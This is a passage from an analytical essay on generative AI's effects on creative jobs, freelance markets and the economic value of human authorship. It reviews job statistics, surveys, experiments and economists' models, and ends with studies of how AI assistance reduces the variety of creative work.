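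Later job counts look much worse. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports an analysis of government statistics by the data journalist Joseph Politano, which found that the United States lost more than 200,000 creative jobs in four years, almost 50,000 of them in the last year. Graphic design, broadcasting, publishing, film and sound recording lost the most, while museums and the performing arts added jobs. AI would produce that pattern, but so would audiences returning to live events after the pandemic.

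Film and music had other troubles too. Axios (2026) points to company mergers, productions moving abroad and the end of the boom in streaming shows. Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026) counts about 114,000 creative jobs lost in California since late 2022, or 14 percent, with a loss of 29.6 percent in film, television and sound. One of its headings says that AI is not the reason. Other causes probably explain much of the loss, but job totals alone can't rule out that AI contributed.

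Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found that American job postings for creative professionals rose between two counts six months apart. Adobe sells AI tools to these workers, and hiring also varies with the seasons.

### Freelance platforms

The evidence of lost work is clearer on websites where clients hire freelancers for single projects. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the job histories of about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, one of the largest such sites, from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT's release, the number of jobs a month for people who offered writing, editing and proofreading fell by 2 percent relative to less affected occupations, and their earnings fell by 5.2 percent. Designers and artists had nearly identical losses after the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney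 came out in 2022.

Since earnings fell more than the number of jobs, the average job seems to have paid about 3 percent less. Clients may have paid lower rates or hired people only for smaller jobs. Hui and colleagues had too little information on hours to tell which.

Job postings fell much further. *Who Is AI Replacing?*, by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, found that postings for writing and coding jobs fell 21 percent within eight months of ChatGPT's release, relative to jobs that need more manual skill. Postings for writing jobs alone fell 30 percent, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports a 17 percent drop for image creation. It also describes a study by Teutloff and colleagues in which demand for writing and translation fell most for short jobs.

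A 21 percent drop in job postings can be consistent with a 2 percent drop in jobs per freelancer, because Hui and colleagues could see only people whose profiles were still active in April 2023. If a fifth of the jobs vanish and a fifth of the freelancers give up, those who remain have as many jobs each as before. One study in the review found that the number of active freelancers in writing and translation shrank, though demand fell faster.

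*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, provides more recent figures. The table shows each kind of work as a share of all Upwork postings. The 2025 shares are calculated from the changes given in the report.

| Kind of work | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 1.84% | 1.27% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% |
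| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% |

Content writing, one of the most common uses of ChatGPT in the comparison, lost nearly a third of its share in a year. Video work's share grew, perhaps because clients still wanted someone to deliver a finished film. But Chin and colleagues indicate that total postings fell between early 2023 and early 2025, so the amount of video work may have fallen even as its share rose. Both companies also benefit if the public believes that AI creates work for freelancers.

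The pattern is also loose. Of 63 kinds of work, 43 lost share where ChatGPT use was relatively high or gained share where it was low. About 32 would have done so by chance.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) examines client spending using payment records from Ramp, the expense-management company Stevens works for. More than half of the businesses that paid freelance platforms in spring 2022 paid them nothing in spring 2025. The businesses that had relied most on the platforms spent three cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic for each dollar less they spent on freelancers.

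Three cents probably understates the cost of replacing a dollar of human work. Stevens selected businesses that were already using freelancers in early 2022, and some of their projects would have ended by 2025 even without AI. In the next group down, the figure was 30 cents. The platforms also supply programmers and consultants, so the savings did not all come from creative work.

### Why national and platform figures differ

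Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that a salaried job combines many tasks and that employers are slow to rewrite contracts. A shop's marketing assistant might write product descriptions on Monday and organise events the rest of the week. If AI writes the descriptions, the assistant keeps the job, but a freelancer who only wrote descriptions loses all their work, and the client can switch to AI within a week.

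Platform work is also a small part of the total. If one creative worker in twenty earns a living from it and those people lose a fifth of their income, average income across the whole group falls by 1 percent. That change would be hard to detect in a national survey.

Platforms also attract the work that is easiest to specify and hand over. Stephany (2026), in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it*, gives polishing a speech and designing a logo as examples of jobs that people now take to ChatGPT. The experience of logo designers on Upwork is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to playwrights. Platform data can also exaggerate the damage, because some freelancers may replace lost jobs with work off the platform. Hui and colleagues couldn't observe that work, though they cite earlier evidence that it is a limited substitute for platform jobs.

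### Losses by occupation

Illustrators report the most direct replacement. In a 2026 survey of 549 illustrators by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 46 percent said they had lost work because a client chose AI, up 14 percentage points from 2025. More than half had earned less over the previous twelve months (Corrêa de Brito, 2026, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*).

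Clients had also hired 36 percent of the illustrators surveyed to copy an AI-generated picture. These illustrators still got a commission, but they didn't choose the idea or the composition. The survey doesn't measure how much work people lost, so an illustrator who lost one job out of fifty would count the same as one who lost forty. Illustrators with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond. The association campaigns on the issue, and was one of five organisations behind the report described in Creative Boom's *Brave New World?*. That report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators and calls for urgent action.

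In a survey answered by about 600 of the some 3,000 members of Britain's Association of Photographers, 58 percent of respondents had lost work to AI, yet their income had risen 10 percent in a year, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026). Income may appear to have risen because the survey missed photographers who had left the profession, as in the example of the 100 illustrators.

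Translators have lost work even though AI translations are not clearly better. Stevens cites a study in which demand for skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent. In the blind test of literary translations, readers tended to prefer the published human version. Clients who need a manual or a website translated evidently accept lower quality than a keen reader of novels would. Translators can therefore lose commissions to AI long before readers prefer its work in a blind test, if it is cheap and good enough for the purpose.

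Composers are the most exposed artists in Makridis's ranking. In a 2026 survey by the royalty collector PRS for Music, quoted in *Dream machine* (2026), four in five British music creators said they worry about competition from AI music. Those who used AI reported higher earnings than those who didn't. AI may have helped them, but busy composers also have more reason to try tools that save time. In another survey, 87 percent of musicians used AI somewhere in their work. If that is typical, non-users are a small and perhaps unusual comparison group.

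The evidence on voice actors and screenwriters comes mostly from interviews, which can show how people lose work but not how many do. For *The Starving Artist vs. A.I*, Petre and Ticona spent a year talking to voice actors, screenwriters, authors and visual artists. They describe "a perilous moment for creative life in America".

Davies and colleagues are more hopeful about visual effects, where they say wages and employment have risen as the technology improved. They cite a projection that the industry will grow from $10.8 billion in 2023 to $25 billion in 2030. But most of the rise in wages and employment came before generative AI, which can make a whole shot instead of helping an artist finish one.

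### An experiment with 219 illustrators

A creator who works faster can earn more, at least until clients lower the fee. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) tested what illustrators do with the time they save. The 219 participants were professionals and art students in China. Their average age was about 23, and only about a quarter had ever worked full-time in art or design.

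Each person illustrated two passages from well-known novels and had up to 150 minutes for each picture. Everyone drew the first by hand. For the second, 168 of them could use Tiamat, an image generator, while the other 51 worked without AI. The best pictures won prizes of up to 10,000 yuan. Expert judges, who didn't know who had used AI, scored the finished pictures and snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

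With AI, the average picture reached 53 points out of 100 within 15 minutes, a level that took an hour by hand. Progress then slowed, and after 90 minutes the AI-assisted pictures were no longer significantly better than those made by hand. With and without AI, people were more likely to stop when the last 15 minutes had added little, and to a similar degree. The gains shrank sooner with AI, and access to it shortened the average session by 24 minutes, with many people stopping after about an hour.

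Chen and colleagues stress that 36 percent of illustrators made a worse picture with AI than without, and that most of these had also spent less time on it. They conclude that AI harmed these people's motivation more than it helped their productivity. But scores vary from one picture to the next, so about half would have done worse the second time even if AI had made no difference. Average quality rose slightly, though the rise could be due to chance. There is firmer evidence that illustrators saved time without making worse pictures on average, which raises hourly pay for those paid by the picture.

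The experiment also suggests that AI makes drawing skill matter less. Without AI, people who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second, with a correlation of 0.43 (1 would be a perfect match). Among AI users the correlation was 0.13, and the true figure could easily be zero. The weakest illustrators appeared to gain most, though the differences between groups could be due to chance. An illustrator with twenty years' experience might still stand out, but the experiment included few such people.

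Freelancers can profit from AI while it shrinks their market. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used generative AI, 16 said it was replacing human work, and 13 did both. One designer said AI took at most 15 minutes to make a logo that used to take three to five days. The first designer to work that fast can take on many more clients, but the fee is likely to fall once every designer and the clients themselves can work as fast.

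### Where beginners learn

Many creative careers start with dull work. The screenwriter Nick Geisler began by writing articles for a how-to website in the mid-2010s. In *The Problem With Letting AI Do the Grunt Work*, he points out that ChatGPT can now write such articles. Beginners in animation traditionally draw the frames between an animator's key drawings. At K&K Design in Nagoya, AI cut that job from a week to a few hours.

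Junior creative jobs train people at little cost to the employer. Suppose a junior copywriter earns $30,000 a year and produces copy worth $30,000. The employer breaks even, and the junior learns the trade. If AI can produce the same copy for $1,000, hiring the junior costs the employer $29,000 more than using AI. An employer might pay that to have a skilled writer in five years, but the writer could leave for a rival once trained, so even agencies that want experienced writers could prefer to let other agencies train them.

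Employment data fit this account, but they aren't specific to creative work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, covers workers in all fields. Among those aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell about 14 percent relative to the least exposed jobs. The effects on older workers were much smaller and could be due to chance. The comparison controls for changes that affect a whole firm, so a slump at a few employers can't explain the drop among young workers. Teutloff and colleagues found a similar split among freelancers in work that complements AI, such as machine-learning programming, where demand rose for skilled people and fell for novices.

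Using AI may also slow learning among people who do find work. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that freelancers get caught in a loop in which falling demand pushes them to rely on AI to keep up, so they practise less and their skills lose even more value. The argument is plausible, but practice doesn't have to come from paid work. Few novelists learned their craft in a junior post, and a teenager with a video model can now direct a short film without being hired by a studio.

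### Who gains?

Clients gain most directly, because they pay much less for copy and pictures than freelancers charged. Among creators, a name helps only if the audience knows it. Readers look for a novelist they already like, but hardly anyone knows who wrote the text on a hotel's website.

Hui and colleagues found no sign that highly rated or well-paid freelancers lost less work than others, and some sign that they lost more. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* quotes Hui as saying that each extra 1 percent in past earnings was associated with a further 1.7 percent fall in monthly income. That can't be right as stated, because someone who had earned twice as much as a colleague would have lost about 70 percent of their income by comparison, when the average loss was 5.2 percent. The 1.7 percent probably applies to each increase in past earnings of about 2.7 times, a common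 unit in such calculations, which would make the extra loss small.

People who produce in bulk can also do well, as Coral Hart has with her romances. Other people can now make work they could not have made before. The stock-image site, for example, gained many new sellers once it accepted AI pictures. Most newcomers will probably earn little, since earnings per book have already fallen in most genres of self-published fiction.

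Freelancers who can build AI into a larger project may be better placed. Chin and colleagues found that clients on Upwork advertised fixed budgets about 52 percent higher for AI-related projects than for other projects in the same category and month. Some of the AI-related projects were bigger, but advertised hourly rates for AI-related work were higher too.

Other freelancers have tried to move upmarket. Chin and colleagues cite research by Yiu and colleagues in which freelancers more exposed to AI left their old fields and bid for more valuable contracts. Some couldn't make this move, because their skills were often specific to their old field.

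### Forecasts of lost income

CISAC, the confederation of authors' societies, forecasts that people in music will lose almost a quarter of their income by 2028, according to heise online's *AI study*. CISAC represents creators and wants stricter rules for AI, and its forecast depends on several assumptions.

The study's forecast depends partly on how fast AI grows. It expects AI companies' turnover to rise from 3 billion euros to 64 billion in 2028, more than doubling every year for four years. The forecast also depends on where the money comes from. When a Spotify subscriber starts paying for Suno, the AI company's income grows, but musicians lose money directly only if the subscriber cancels Spotify.

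The size of the loss also depends on what it is measured against. If musicians' total income would have grown by 7 percent a year without AI, it would be 31 percent higher after four years. Losing 24 percent of that would leave musicians with almost what they earn now. That is a real loss compared with what they could have had, but it is very different from losing a quarter of today's income.

By late 2026, AI tracks were getting less than half a percent of the streams that earn money on Deezer. That share would have to grow enormously for AI tracks to take a quarter of royalties by 2028. But Deezer hides AI tracks from recommendations, and its figure doesn't cover what musicians earn from films and advertisements, where a single client can switch to AI suddenly.

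The consulting firm CVL Economics forecast that AI would disrupt more than 200,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026. Politano's count of lost creative jobs is similar in size but covers different industries, and "disrupt" can include jobs that change without disappearing. Politano's count also doesn't show how many of the losses AI caused.

### If AI is better than the best professionals

When AI is better than the average illustrator but worse than the best, it still makes sense for illustrators to improve their skills. Suppose a client values an AI picture at $500, or $800 after an excellent illustrator has reworked it. The illustrator can charge up to $300. If a new model's picture is worth $800 before she reworks it, and she can add only $50 to its value, she can charge at most $50, although she is as skilled as before.

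Chen and colleagues say that AI-assisted work must bring a quick early gain and then slow progress towards excellence. That follows only if excellence takes as long to reach as before. Their illustrators used a 2024 image generator, whose pictures still needed plenty of fixing. If the first picture is already better than anything the illustrator could make in 150 minutes, extra work adds nothing and may make it worse. Many people might keep working anyway. In the experiment, when 15 minutes of work had brought no improvement, only about one in six AI users stopped within the next 15 minutes.

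Professionals may also be slow to recognise that their work no longer helps. In Conlon and Schwardmann's games market, professional designers expected to beat the AI but lost to it. A studio could keep paying experts to correct AI work after the corrections had stopped improving it.

The effect of losing junior posts also depends on whether AI outperforms the best people. While they still outperform AI, training too few juniors creates a shortage of them, which should raise their pay and give employers a reason to start training again. If AI outperforms them, clients who care only about the result won't notice the shortage. Moving upmarket would no longer help either, because there would be no higher grade of work to move to.

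Some work would remain for reasons other than the quality of the product. Dancers and stage actors perform in person, and some clients need a person to take responsibility for mistakes. A designer who spends a week helping a restaurant owner work out what she wants is selling that help as well as the drawing, though this advantage lasts only until the owner finds it just as easy to work it out with an AI.

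## Will people keep paying for human authorship?

People still pay to watch humans play chess, although a computer beat the world champion in a 1997 match. They also pay far more for a concert than for a month of streaming. In both cases, they are buying something only a person can provide. With a novel or a recorded song, the buyer gets a copy and never meets the person who made it. There is much less evidence that people will keep paying extra for copies of human work.

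### Why spending might move towards people

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas makes the most developed argument for optimism. Imas is a professor at the University of Chicago and also works for Google DeepMind. He expects a growing share of spending to go to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them.

Suppose a household spends $40,000 a year on things machines can make and $10,000 on restaurants, lessons and concerts. If AI halves the price of the first group, the household can buy the same things and have $20,000 left over. If it spends half of that on more restaurants, lessons and concerts, the share of its budget going to these services rises from 20 to 40 percent. Automation can't easily lower their prices too, because replacing the human would remove part of what the household is paying for.

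Similarly, about 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900 and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people who could afford more than food spent the extra money on other things. Imas cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes explain more than 75 percent of such shifts between sectors. He also notes that the richest fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and that the gap is wider for dining out, entertainment and education. That comparison is rough, since the entertainment category in the survey he uses also includes televisions and pets.

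The argument assumes the household still has its $50,000 after AI arrives. Imas accepts that wages may shrink as a share of total income, and he thinks his argument fits rich countries best. He told Fortune that workers would have time to move into new jobs if the change were gradual, but might not if it were fast (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason*).

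Even if Imas is right, novelists may not benefit. In the same interview, he called performers and art "red herrings" and said he was thinking of nurses, teachers and baristas. His main example is Starbucks, which cut staff, decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas. Customers meet their barista, but few readers meet a book's author. Spending could therefore move towards in-person service and away from novels.

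### One print or five hundred

Imas also argues that people never get enough of relational goods, because part of the appeal is having something others want and can't get. Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, tested this in four experiments. In one, people stated the most they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. Some first heard that the experimenter would bar a random part of the group from buying it. Those who could still buy offered nearly 50 percent more than people in a group with no exclusions.

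In another experiment, 100 people said what they would pay for an art print if everyone could buy it, and what they would pay if only 60 of them, picked at random, could. The median offer was 50 percent higher in the second case. Imas writes in the essay that such offers "roughly doubled", which is more than these results show. A further experiment suggests that buyers cared about how much other people wanted the print, as well as its scarcity. When participants learned that the others wanted it less than they did, excluding those people from buying it no longer raised offers.

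These experiments show that people value exclusivity, but they did not compare human work with AI work, as a later experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel did. People bid real money for physical art prints described as made with or without AI, and as either the only copy or one of many. Imas told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that "many" meant 500 and that separate groups saw each description. Being the only copy raised the value of human art by 44 percent and of AI art by 21 percent. Imas and Mandel think the increase was smaller for AI art because people believe an AI picture can always be made again, however few copies exist.

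Suppose people would pay $20 for one of 500 human prints and $18 for one of 500 AI prints. With these percentages, a unique human print would be worth $28.80 and a unique AI print $21.78. The human print would be worth about $7 more than the AI print if both were unique, but only $2 more if each were one of 500.

The size of the difference is uncertain. Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the value of AI prints, but wrote in his essay that exclusivity added 21 percent. Neither account gives the number of bidders.

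The result is less encouraging for most authors and musicians than it looks. A streaming service can play a song to a billion people whether a human or a machine made it, so the human song is no more exclusive. If the human advantage depends on exclusivity, it should be largest for paintings, commissions and signed editions, and smallest for e-books and streams.

Sellers of machine-made goods can create scarcity too. Kim, Shin and Shin (2026), in *Enhancing the authenticity of AI-designed souvenirs*, found that AI design reduced a souvenir's appeal less when people believed the souvenir was available only for a limited time.

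### The aura of an original

Imas connects his findings to "The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction", an essay the German critic Walter Benjamin wrote in the mid-1930s. Benjamin used "aura" for the authority an original work has because it exists in one place and has its own history of owners, damage and repair. Even a perfect reproduction lacks that history. Benjamin thought mass reproduction was destroying the aura. He argued that it makes no sense to ask which print of a photograph is authentic, because a negative can yield any number of them.

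Famous originals have stayed expensive despite being copied. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell puts the value of the *Mona Lisa* at about $900 million, perhaps more than all its prints and replicas combined. The legal scholar Amy Adler asks in *Artificial Authenticity* (2023) why people pay so much for originals when they could download or 3D-print identical copies. She asks the same about NFTs, digital tokens that record who owns a file that anyone may be able to copy. Sellers of NFTs can create an "original" where no unique object exists, and sellers of machine art could do the same.

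Walter Benjamin's idea that an original artwork has an aura its copies lack doesn't fit novels well. Publishers have sold novels as identical copies for centuries, and few readers enjoy a paperback less because the original manuscript is in a library. If readers value a novel's human origin, they must care about the author rather than the physical book.

Benjamin thought film studios promoted a star's personality to replace the aura that film had destroyed. Publishers can promote novelists in the same way, but this works best for authors readers have already heard of.

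### How a mild taste for human work could dominate spending

In Trammell's essay, he shows that people might end up spending nearly all their money on human work even if they like it only a little. His model gives a person's wellbeing as

10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)

where K is the amount of machine-made goods the person has, L is the amount of human work, and e is about 2.72. Machine goods can add up to 10 points of wellbeing and human work only 1. But each further unit of either adds less than the one before, and its price depends on how much it adds. As machines fill the world with goods, one more becomes almost worthless. Human work stays scarce because each person has only so many hours to sell.

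The middle column of the table shows the results of this formula when human work is fixed at 1 unit per person. The last column shows the results if human work instead grows as fast as machine goods, as it might if people could copy it freely.

| Machine goods per person | Share of spending on human work, if it stays scarce | Share if it grows as fast as machine goods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
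| 3 | 20% | 9% |
| 5 | 52% | 9% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |

When the quantity of machine goods doubles from 5 units to 10, their price relative to human work falls by more than 99 percent, so people spend far less on them in total.

Human work is also a luxury in this model. With 5 units of machine goods and 1 unit of human work per person, people with less than about 38 percent of the average budget buy no human work. Above that level, the share people spend on human work rises with their budget, approaching five sixths for very large budgets.

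The result in the middle column holds only if people tire of machine goods quickly enough that doubling the quantity eventually cuts the price by more than half. Human work must also stay scarce. Concerts do, because a singer can't perform in two halls at once. Her recordings are less scarce, because although copyright lets her limit the number of copies and keep the price up, listeners can turn to a century of other people's recordings. For books and recorded music, the last column is probably closer to the truth.

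### New inventions and limited time

Trammell expects wages to fall towards zero as a share of all income in the long run, though a taste for human work would slow the fall. His main reason is that people keep inventing new things to buy, and advanced AI would speed up invention. He imagines an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 who predicts that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they want, and will spend the rest of their money on singers. A thousand years later, people spend it on things like cars and smartphones, and almost none of it goes to singers.

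Imas replies that rich people's purchases today are a better guide. Billionaires can already buy all the machine-made goods they want, but still spend heavily on handmade clothes, human cooking and art by named artists. Trammell answers in a comment on Imas's essay that the rich have probably bought more human services than the poor since the Dark Ages. Societies have become hundreds of times richer since then, yet the share they spend on human performers is still close to zero.

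Trammell's point is strong because billionaires' spending on today's goods doesn't show how anyone will spend money on goods that AI has yet to invent, just as a medieval lord's spending couldn't show how people would spend money on smartphones. Imas's argument holds up better over the next decade or two, when people will still be choosing mostly among familiar goods.

Limited time may be a bigger problem for authors. Reading a novel takes perhaps eight hours, during which the reader can't read another. Suppose a reader values an hour with the human's novel at $2, including the value she places on its human authorship, and an hour with the machine's novel at $3. If the machine's novel costs her less than $1 an hour, she chooses it even when the human's is free, so the author can't win her back by cutting the price.

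When Trammell adds time to his formula, people give up human work completely once machine entertainment is good enough. That result is too extreme for books, since most readers like variety and would probably still spend some time on human authors. But those authors would compete for a smaller share of each reader's time.

### How many authors could live on the premium?

Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 percent of American GDP, according to Forethought, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6 percent of GDP. Wages in all sectors are about 60 percent of GDP, so the sector provides at most about 1 percent of all pay. It could grow several times over and still employ only a small part of the workforce.

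In the survey *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human work. But when readers in Abel and Johnson's study bid real money for a story, they offered no more if they thought a person had written it. Conlon and Schwardmann also used real money, in a market for computer games. They told some buyers that the human designer would receive whatever they offered for the game, and told others that their offer would not affect the designer's pay. Buyers offered no more for human-designed games when the money would go to the designer.

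When asked afterwards who had designed a game, buyers were right 93 percent of the time, so inattention to the labels doesn't explain this result. But the designers were strangers, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that buyers might care more if they knew the person. They are also unsure whether their findings extend to markets with stars, such as music and books.

If the premium depends on familiarity, most of it will go to people who are already well known. Suppose 100 million readers each pay an extra $20 a year for books written by humans. That $2 billion could pay 50,000 authors $40,000 each if readers spread it evenly. If 90 percent goes to famous authors, the rest supports only 5,000 at that income. Trammell raises the same possibility for the whole economy, where a few top entertainers could earn a large share of income while most people's wages dwindled.

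In *Someday we will all be artists*, the economist Imas predicts that most people may one day do work we would now call art or craft. A reader replied in the comments that more people would make art but fewer would be recognised as artists, because skill would no longer set anyone apart. Imas answers that people don't need to be Picasso, as long as their involvement makes a product feel personal. That could work for a potter with forty regular customers, but a novelist with forty readers would have to charge each of them $1,000 a year to earn $40,000.

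### Where machines and copies have already won

Chess is the most encouraging precedent, because people spend more in total on watching humans play than on watching programs, even though the programs are much stronger. Spectators pay to see which of two people will win rather than to see the best moves, and organisers ban computer help because it would spoil the contest. When players or commentators want to know which move was best, they use a program. Chess therefore supports the idea of a human premium for live contests, but counts against it when people want only the answer. The support from live contests may not extend to novels, which aren't contests and which nobody watches being written.

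Recorded music has not replaced concerts either. Imas doubts that anyone would pay $6,500 to hear an AI-generated album live, even if it were as good as Taylor Swift's *Midnights*. Recordings also help singers sell tickets, because most fans discover singers through them. If AI-generated songs take over playlists, unknown human singers may find it harder to attract enough fans to fill a hall.

A high ticket price doesn't guarantee a large industry. A seat at a play often costs more than one at the cinema, but people spend much more on films in total. Some musicians might keep earning a living by performing live instead of recording, but there would be fewer places for them than recorded music once offered. Novelists can give readings, though few could live on the fees.

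Handmade goods have done worse. Factories took most of the market for clothes and furniture from craftspeople by selling adequate products for much less. Imas argues that people will return to human-made goods once basic products are cheap and incomes are high. But shirts have been cheap in rich countries for decades, and most people there still buy factory-made ones. Either incomes are still too low for the return Imas predicts, or most people don't care enough about who made their shirts to pay more.

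People care more about human authorship for some products than for others. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments published in 2021 in which participants chose between human-made and machine-made glasses at the same price. They preferred machine-made lenses, where precision matters, but overwhelmingly preferred human-made frames, which they wanted to be unusual. They also preferred a human tattooist to a robot, but were more willing to let a robot remove a tattoo than apply one.

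People use novels and songs to express who they are, as they do with eyeglass frames. A train timetable is more like a lens. But in the glasses experiment, human work cost participants nothing extra. Real handmade frames usually cost more, and the experiment doesn't show how many people would still choose them at the higher price.

Painting survived photography, which became available to the public in 1839. By the 1850s, Parisian studios were producing thousands of photographic portraits a year, and many portrait painters lost their livelihoods. Painters then turned to things the camera couldn't do. The Impressionists painted how light changes through the day, and later movements went further from realistic likeness. Imas calls this perhaps the most explosive period of innovation in Western art and says that more people make a living as artists today than ever before. He gives no figures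 for the number of working artists, and growth in population and wealth could explain much of any increase.

The new movements did little for portrait painters who had already lost their clients. The comparison with AI is also weak, because a camera could only record what was in front of it, while an image generator can imitate Monet, or a new style soon after someone invents it. Painters could avoid competing with the camera by changing what they painted. Changing style won't protect an artist from AI for long, but a personal story or a reputation is harder to copy.

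### Could tastes change?

Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers behind the glasses experiments, expects the preference for human work on such personal items to last, and thinks it may grow as machines do more. Some evidence supports this. In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, people valued art 62 percent less when it carried an AI label. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports related experiments in which human-labelled art gained value when people saw it beside AI-labelled art. The spread of AI art could therefore make human art seem more special, as long as buyers can tell them apart.

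Buyers often can't tell whether a person or AI made a picture. In an online test with 11,123 participants, reported in *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) found that people were 22 percentage points more likely to think a person had made a picture if it was their favourite. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose a favourite that AI had made. Without proof of origin, some buyers will pay the premium for human work when they buy pictures made by AI.

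Younger people may care less about human makers because they grow up with good machine work. Trammell points out that many passengers already prefer a driverless taxi to one with a human driver, but few people chose taxis for the driver's company, so this is weak evidence about singers. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might preserve the taste for human company, because people who enjoy it are more likely to find a partner and have children, but evolution is far too slow to determine what the next generation will buy. People who want human partners and friends could also be happy to read novels written by machines.

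Buyers may also come to value AI artists for their own sake. A portrait by the humanoid robot Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million. Christie's held its first auction devoted to AI art in early 2025, and *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (van Heerden, 2025) describes the protests against it by artists worried about their work being used as training data. These sales show that some collectors will buy art made with AI. But people designed and promoted Ai-Da, and the buyer probably paid partly for novelty, which later robot portraits won't have.

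A lasting attachment to an AI author would be a more serious threat to human ones. Imas describes becoming a fan of the band Geese and reading everything he could find about its members, which made him like the music more. He takes this as evidence that listeners want a relationship with a human artist. But he was reading about strangers who didn't know he existed. An AI author could remember each reader, answer every letter and discuss the next book with them, which no popular novelist has time to do. Some readers would find that relationship empty because there is no person behind it, but others might prefer it to being one of a million fans.

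## What would it do to culture and to people's reasons for creating?

Writers who take ideas from an AI model tend to write stories that readers rate more highly but that are more alike. AI has also widened variety in some markets, because it lets people make things that would not have been worth making before. Researchers know much less about how AI affects people's reasons for creating. Professional Go players became more inventive after a program beat one of the best players, but some trained writers lost confidence when they learned they had preferred AI-written prose.

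### Better stories, less variety

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers, set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. Some wrote alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for either one three-sentence idea or up to five, but couldn't copy and paste the text. Another 600 people rated the stories before learning which writers had access to AI.

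Stories by writers who could get five ideas from AI scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than unaided ones. They also scored 9.0 percent higher for "usefulness", a measure of how well they suited their audience and how publishable they seemed. Most of the gains went to people who had done poorly on a short creativity test, which asked for ten words as different from one another as possible. Raters judged their stories up to 26.6 percent better written. The highest scorers on the test gained almost nothing.

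Doshi and Hauser then used software to compare the meaning of each story with the average of the others in its group. Access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points. Scores for the unaided stories spanned 8.1 points, so the AI-assisted stories were more alike but far from identical.

Suppose ten people each write a sea story. Working alone, they come up with ten different plots, seven of them dull. If GPT-4 suggests a treasure map to the seven writers with dull plots, each of their stories may improve. Someone who reads one of the ten stories is probably better off, but someone who reads them all finds a treasure map in seven. Doshi and Hauser's raters each read only two stories on each subject, so they would seldom have noticed any repetition.

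The two researchers compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but together they produce less variety. In a real market, repetition would also hurt the writers. Once readers tire of treasure maps, a writer with a different plot has an advantage, provided readers can find the book.

Later studies also found AI writing less varied than human writing. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added roughly two to eight times more to a collection's variety than GPT-4 essays did. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories by ten models with stories from a Reddit writing forum and found the models' plots more alike. But *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), which pooled earlier experiments, concluded that people working with AI produce more similar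 work only in some settings.

### What counts as variety

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, measure variety as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, the variety of the whole collection is

(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M

where H is the average difference between two works made without AI, A is the difference between two made with it, and M is the difference between one of each.

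Suppose H is 1, A is 0.5 and M is 1.1, so that AI-assisted works are much like one another but unlike what people come up with alone. If 10 percent of people use AI, variety rises slightly, to 1.01. It returns to about 1 at 30 percent, then falls to 0.93 at 50 percent and 0.5 when everyone uses AI. The earliest users bring in ideas that nobody else had, and later users repeat them. Several of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments showed such a rise and fall, mainly when people had access to a mix of models. The researchers simulated the spread of AI by combining works from separate groups rather than observing people take it up.

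Variety also depends on which part of the work AI does. Nguyen and colleagues had people write very short stories and invent hypotheses, for example about why the stars might be going out one by one. When AI supplied ideas and people did the writing, the hypotheses were more varied than unaided ones, and the stories were only slightly less varied than unaided ones. Variety was lower when people supplied the ideas and AI did the writing.

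An experiment with metaphors seems to contradict this, but in both experiments the parts that AI worded lost the most variety. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, found that metaphors became more alike when AI suggested them. When people thought of their own metaphors and AI only helped explain them, the metaphors stayed almost as varied as unaided ones, but the explanations became more alike. Doshi and Hauser's result suggests that an AI idea can make stories somewhat more alike even when a person writes every sentence.

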